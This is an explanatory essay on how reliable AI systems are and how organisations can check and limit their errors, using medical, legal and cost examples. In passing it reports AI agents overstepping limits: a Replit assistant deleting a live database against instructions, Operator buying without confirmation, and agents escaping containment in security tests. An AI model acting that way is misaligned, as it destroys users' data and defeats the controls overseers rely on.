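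An overall error rate is a poor guide to how harmful the errors are. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, OpenAI's o3 was among the most accurate models at answering questions about a fixed set of instructions, but a large proportion of its errors were harmful. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), the share of conversations that met the standard for clinical safety ranged from 56% to 99%, depending on the model. The weakest open models invented details such as pharmacy information, while agents built on recent Claude and GPT models seldom did.

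### Invented cases in court

In 2023, two lawyers in New York used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. Their filing cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist, with made-up quotations. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions that ChatGPT had also produced. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge named on an invented opinion. He punished them mainly for standing by the cases instead of correcting the mistake.

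This account comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database in which the French lawyer Damien Charlotin collects rulings about material that AI invented. It contained 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October, it had 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the company Vaquill. That is an average of five new entries a day, although some may concern older rulings that Charlotin found later.

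The count can't show how often legal AI tools make mistakes, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and others prepared with them. It also leaves out inventions that no court noticed, and it can grow because more people use AI or judges check more carefully.

Specialised tools reduce the problem by looking up real documents and giving them to the model before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. But a tool that retrieves a real case can still misstate what the court decided. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports a study by Magesh and colleagues in which leading legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time.

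The consequences vary. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who had to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course, though the judge granted part of his motion. Charlotin told the agency that some lawyers still win because they are right about the law. In those cases, the invented citations damaged the lawyer's credibility and wasted the court's time, but the argument didn't depend on them.

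### How many tests does it take to show that errors are rare?

Suppose that a model fails with probability p on each use, and that its failures are independent. The chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), so

np ≈ −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

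p ≈ 3 / n

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so a perfect score on 100 tests shows only that the rate is probably below 3%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

The four systems that recognised every urological emergency were tested on only 25. By this rule, they could still miss about one such emergency in nine (the approximation gives 3/25, or 12%, and the exact calculation gives 11.3%). Each system answered each case three times, but the 75 answers don't count as 75 independent cases, because a system that recognises a case once tends to recognise it again.

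The tests also have to resemble real use. A model could pass 30,000 neatly written cases and still fail when patients contradict themselves. Test results from one hospital are weak evidence of how the model will perform at another hospital whose patients speak a different language or have different illnesses.

To be likely to pass, a model has to be much better than the target of one failure in 10,000. If its true failure rate is one in 30,000, three times better than the target, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about one in 285,000. Allowing one failure raises the number of tests needed from 30,000 to about 47,000. A tester who finds a failure and fixes it can't count the other 29,999 tests as successes for the new version.

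Somebody also has to decide whether each answer is right. At five minutes per answer, checking 30,000 would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. This takes much less work when software can check the answers.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence of reliability stops being valid when the model, its documents or its tools change, and that developers should retest whatever the change could affect. For a new model, that could be almost everything. A hospital whose supplier updates the model every month would need 360,000 tests a year to keep showing that failures are rarer than one in 10,000. The hospital could stay on an old version, but it would miss the improvements.

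### Targets in aviation and industry

Engineers in other fields have worked with such numbers for decades. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also cite SIL 4, the strictest level in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, and give its limit as a one in 100,000 probability of dangerous failure. For equipment that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, the limit is usually quoted as a range from one in 10,000 down to that figure. The 30,000 tests in the table would only just be enough to show that a system meets the looser end.

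Testing alone can't show that a system meets the aviation target. By the 3/n rule, that would take three billion hours without a catastrophic error, or about 342,000 years. With 1,000 copies running day and night, it would still take about 342 years.

Two systems can be combined so that a catastrophe happens only if both fail. If each fails in one hour out of 32,000 and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Showing that each system is that reliable would take under 100,000 hours of testing. But the calculation depends on independence, and testing that assumption directly would take on the order of a billion hours, because joint failures should be that rare. Different language models often share errors, so assuming independence would be especially risky for them.

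Aviation avoids this problem by relying on more than tests. According to Rabanser and colleagues, flight-critical software has to behave the same way every time, and regulators classify risks by severity. Engineers can also inspect conventional software line by line and trace what each part does, which nobody can yet do with the billions of weights in a language model.

Most uses of AI don't need to meet aviation's standard of reliability, but the rule still applies to lower standards. A clinic that would tolerate one missed emergency in 1,000 has to see at least 3,000 emergencies before it can claim to have met that standard. If one patient in 20 is an emergency, it needs to see about 60,000 patients.

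### Human review

The most common safeguard is to have a person check the model's work. This can fail because people tend to accept a computer's suggestions even when they know enough to reject them, a tendency researchers call *automation bias*.

The management consultants in the 2023 experiment could have ignored GPT-4, but using it made them do 19 points worse on tasks beyond its abilities. Wasted time may explain part of that drop, so automation bias may not account for all of it.

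Reviewers find it harder to stay alert for rare errors. If a model makes one serious mistake in 1,000 letters and a reviewer reads 100 letters a day, the reviewer will see one about every two weeks. Because nearly every letter is fine, checking comes to seem unnecessary. Workload adds to the problem. At the software company that doubled its output, reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

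A check also has to be independent of the model. The lawyers in the Avianca case looked for the decisions after the court questioned them, but they got the copies from ChatGPT. Looking up the cases in a legal database would have exposed the problem immediately.

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in the work they check. If a reviewer finds 24 of 30 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 80%, though with so few errors the true rate could be from about 60% to 90%. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, because a reviewer who finds every typo may still miss a wrong dose. Reviewers can also write down their own answer before they see the model's, so that they have something to compare it with. This takes more time, because the reviewer then does much of the work that the model was supposed to save.

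### Tools, tests and proofs

Some checks don't depend on a person's attention. A program can look up every legal citation, recalculate every total and compare every dose with a permitted range, the same way each time.

Such programs catch only the errors they were built to find. For the Avianca filing, Charlotin's database lists ten problems of invented case law, one of false quotation and seven of misrepresented case law. A citation lookup would catch the invented cases but miss the misrepresented ones, because those cases exist and somebody has to read them to see that they don't support the argument. One US state's new court rule covers both problems by requiring filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited", as quoted by UNC Law Library.

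A tool can also return an accurate answer to the wrong query. If a doctor misspells a drug's name and the model looks up another drug with a similar name, the database will return the other drug's figures. The doctor may trust them more because they came from a database. Showing the doctor which drug the system looked up would make this mistake easier to notice.

Tests of AI-written code have the same weakness, since they cover only the cases somebody thought of. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input.

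The specification can still be wrong. Suppose the specification for the till function that returned zero for a badly formatted file had required it to return the correct total when every line is a plain number, and never to stop with a bad-format error. The faulty function meets both requirements, so a proof that it met the specification would be valid, but the shop would still record zero for a day's sales whenever the till wrote "1,250.00". The proof would have helped only if the specification had also required a warning for bad data.

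Proofs are also hard to apply to most of what language models write, because a proof needs an exact definition of what is being proved. A sorted list can be defined exactly, but nobody has an exact definition of good medical advice. A developer can therefore prove that a sorting program written by a model is correct, but not that the model's next letter to a patient will be safe.

### Declining to answer

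A model that detects its own uncertainty can decline to answer or pass the question to a person. Pan, Hong and Xie argue that this should count as reliable behaviour, not failure.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong. If it declined to give the 100 answers it was least sure of, and 40 of those were wrong, it would make only ten errors in the remaining 900, an error rate of 1.1%. But if its confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, the 100 declined answers would include only about five errors, and the error rate would still be 5%. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, most models' confidence was almost this useless for separating right answers from wrong ones, even on the benchmark where it had improved.

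A system that declines to decide also passes the work to someone else. The chatbots that sent too many psychiatric patients to urgent care avoided most of the dangerous errors by passing uncertain cases to doctors. If thousands of people followed such advice, emergency departments could fill with patients who didn't need them, and patients with real emergencies would wait longer. Cai and colleagues point out that sending everyone to the emergency department would never miss an emergency but would still be wrong for half of their cases.

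A rule can help when the model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. A hospital might send every question about a child, a pregnancy or chest pain to a doctor, regardless of the model's confidence. The rule is easy to test, but it protects patients only from the dangers its writers expected.

### Limited permissions and reversible actions

Other safeguards limit the damage when the model makes mistakes. The system for looking up clinical trials can read its data but can't change it, so the model's mistakes can't corrupt the records.

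Such a limit has to be part of the software, because the model may not follow a written instruction. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. If the assistant's account had lacked permission to delete the database, the same mistake would have produced an error message. They also cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the required confirmation from the user.

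Pan, Hong and Xie recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's and restricting its access as if it were untrusted software. They suggest requiring a person's approval for actions with serious consequences and keeping a way to undo the rest. Approval has the same problem as other human review, particularly if the agent asks so often that people click "yes" without reading.

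Undoing a change also requires someone to notice that it was wrong. A backup from last night can restore a deleted table within minutes. Backups help much less if an agent has been altering one record in 1,000 for six months, because they contain the errors too and people have made decisions based on the incorrect records. Code that passes its tests and fails months later is a similar problem.

An AI system can cause harm even if all it can do is write text. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers, and the dispute went to a tribunal. If a patient delays treatment because of a chatbot's wrong advice, the lost time can't be recovered. Software limits can also fail. Pan, Hong and Xie cite security tests in which agents got past the barriers meant to contain them and affected real systems, while some of the usual protections were reduced or switched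 off.

### Do several safeguards multiply?

Combining safeguards helps most when they miss different errors. Suppose that 1% of a model's letters contain a serious error, an automatic check catches 90% of these errors, and a human reviewer catches 80%. If the two checks are independent, both miss 10% × 20%, or 2%, of the errors, so one letter in 5,000 goes out with a serious error.

The automatic check and the human review may not be independent. Both easily catch an invented case, but both may miss a subtle misreading of a real one. If the reviewer misses everything that the automatic check misses, the review adds nothing, and one letter in 1,000 goes out with a mistake, five times as many as if the checks were independent. Reviewers could also become less careful because they know that software has already checked the letter.

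It therefore makes sense to choose safeguards that work in different ways. Software can check that every citation exists, which leaves the reviewer free to read the cases themselves. A delay before a payment leaves time to catch an error that earlier checks missed.

### When is it worth checking everything?

Checking costs money, so an organisation may reasonably decide to live with some errors. Let e be the share of outputs with an error, L the average cost of an error, c the cost of checking one output, and d the share of errors that checking catches. The expected cost per output is

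without checking = e × L

with checking = c + (1 − d) × e × L

Checking is worthwhile when d × e × L is greater than c, or equivalently, when the loss from an error, L, is greater than c / (d × e).

Suppose a company uses a model to write the 10,000 letters it sends customers each month, and 1% of them contain an error. Checking a letter takes two minutes and costs $1, and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors.

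| Average cost of an error | Accept the errors | Check every letter |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5,000 | $11,000 |
| $125 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| $5,000 | $500,000 | $110,000 |

If an error means a $50 refund, the company should send the letters unchecked. At $5,000 per error, checking saves $390,000 a month, although the company still pays for the 20 errors that the reviewer misses.

If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the break-even point rises from $125 to $1,250. The company would then stop checking for errors that cost $1,000, which it used to check for. This can be the right decision, but only if the error rate is really that low. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes at least 3,000 letters without an error, and a model whose rate is exactly 0.1% would very probably fail that test.

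The average cost of an error is harder to estimate than the error rate. Suppose that 99 errors in 100 cost $50 and the other costs $1 million. The average is about $10,000, so the company should check every letter. But there is an 82% chance that its first 20 errors would all cost $50, and if it judged by those, it would wrongly conclude that checking was a waste of money. For errors that can kill someone, an average in dollars may be the wrong way to decide.

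A company can check only the letters likely to contain expensive errors. If all those errors are in the tenth of the letters that promise money or give legal advice, and software can pick those letters out, checking them costs $1,000 a month instead of the $10,000 it would cost to check every letter. This works only if the company already knows where the expensive errors occur.

Checking can also take longer than doing the work. A lawyer who already knows the relevant cases might write a paragraph faster than they could check one written by a model. In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, the most common concern about AI was unreliability, which included the burden of checking.

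### Should AI be compared with people or with perfection?

Some researchers and doctors conclude that current systems shouldn't work unattended where errors can cause serious harm. Cai and colleagues want human review and clear warnings in urological triage, because some answers could delay care for high-risk patients. Sumant Ranji, a patient-safety specialist, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the decisive test is how these systems perform with real patients, where clinicians currently do better.

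The opposing argument is that people make many mistakes too, so it is unfair to reject a system just because it makes some. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (Roberts, 2026) describes human triage as only moderately accurate and reproducible, and notes that it takes up senior specialists' time. A model that made slightly more mistakes but answered immediately could still leave patients better off if they would otherwise wait for months.

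The doctors in *Sense and Sensitivity* also disagreed with one another. Three doctors judged each case, and their majority answer counted as correct. The method suggests that the doctors' 90.5% score compares each doctor with a majority that included that doctor. If so, the three disagreed on about 28% of the decisions, and the comparison with GPT-4o favoured the doctors because they helped set the answers. GPT-4o still scored slightly higher than the doctors on the original messages, but it lost that lead on the messages with colourful language.

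The human error rate is a fairer standard than perfection, but equal average error rates can hide different risks. Suppose each doctor misses an unusual form of an illness 10% of the time, and a model misses it every time. If the form is rare, this hardly affects the model's average. A patient with this form who sees two doctors has a 1% chance that both miss it, if their errors are independent. Asking the model a second time doesn't help, because it gives the same wrong answer. A widely used model can also repeat the error in thousands of clinics before anyone notices a pattern, whereas one doctor's errors affect only that doctor's patients.

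The comparison also depends on what people would do without the model. Somebody with chest pain at night might otherwise call an emergency line, search the web or do nothing. A chatbot that recognises 96% of emergencies would be better than doing nothing but could be worse than a trained nurse on the phone. A study that compares the chatbot only with specialists can't show whether it is better than what people would otherwise do.

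On present evidence, the case against letting a model work alone is stronger where a single error can cause severe, irreversible harm. A 3.1% rate of dangerous errors is high for such decisions. It would be easier to defend if doctors did no better on the same cases, but Cai and colleagues didn't test doctors on them. Where errors do little harm and are easy to notice and undo, an error rate known to be no worse than people's is a good reason to let a model work alone.

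A fairer test would assign real patients at random to a model or to clinicians, with a doctor ready to step in, and count severe errors separately from minor ones. Showing that either group had fewer than one severe error per 1,000 patients would require at least 3,000 patients in that group, with no severe errors.
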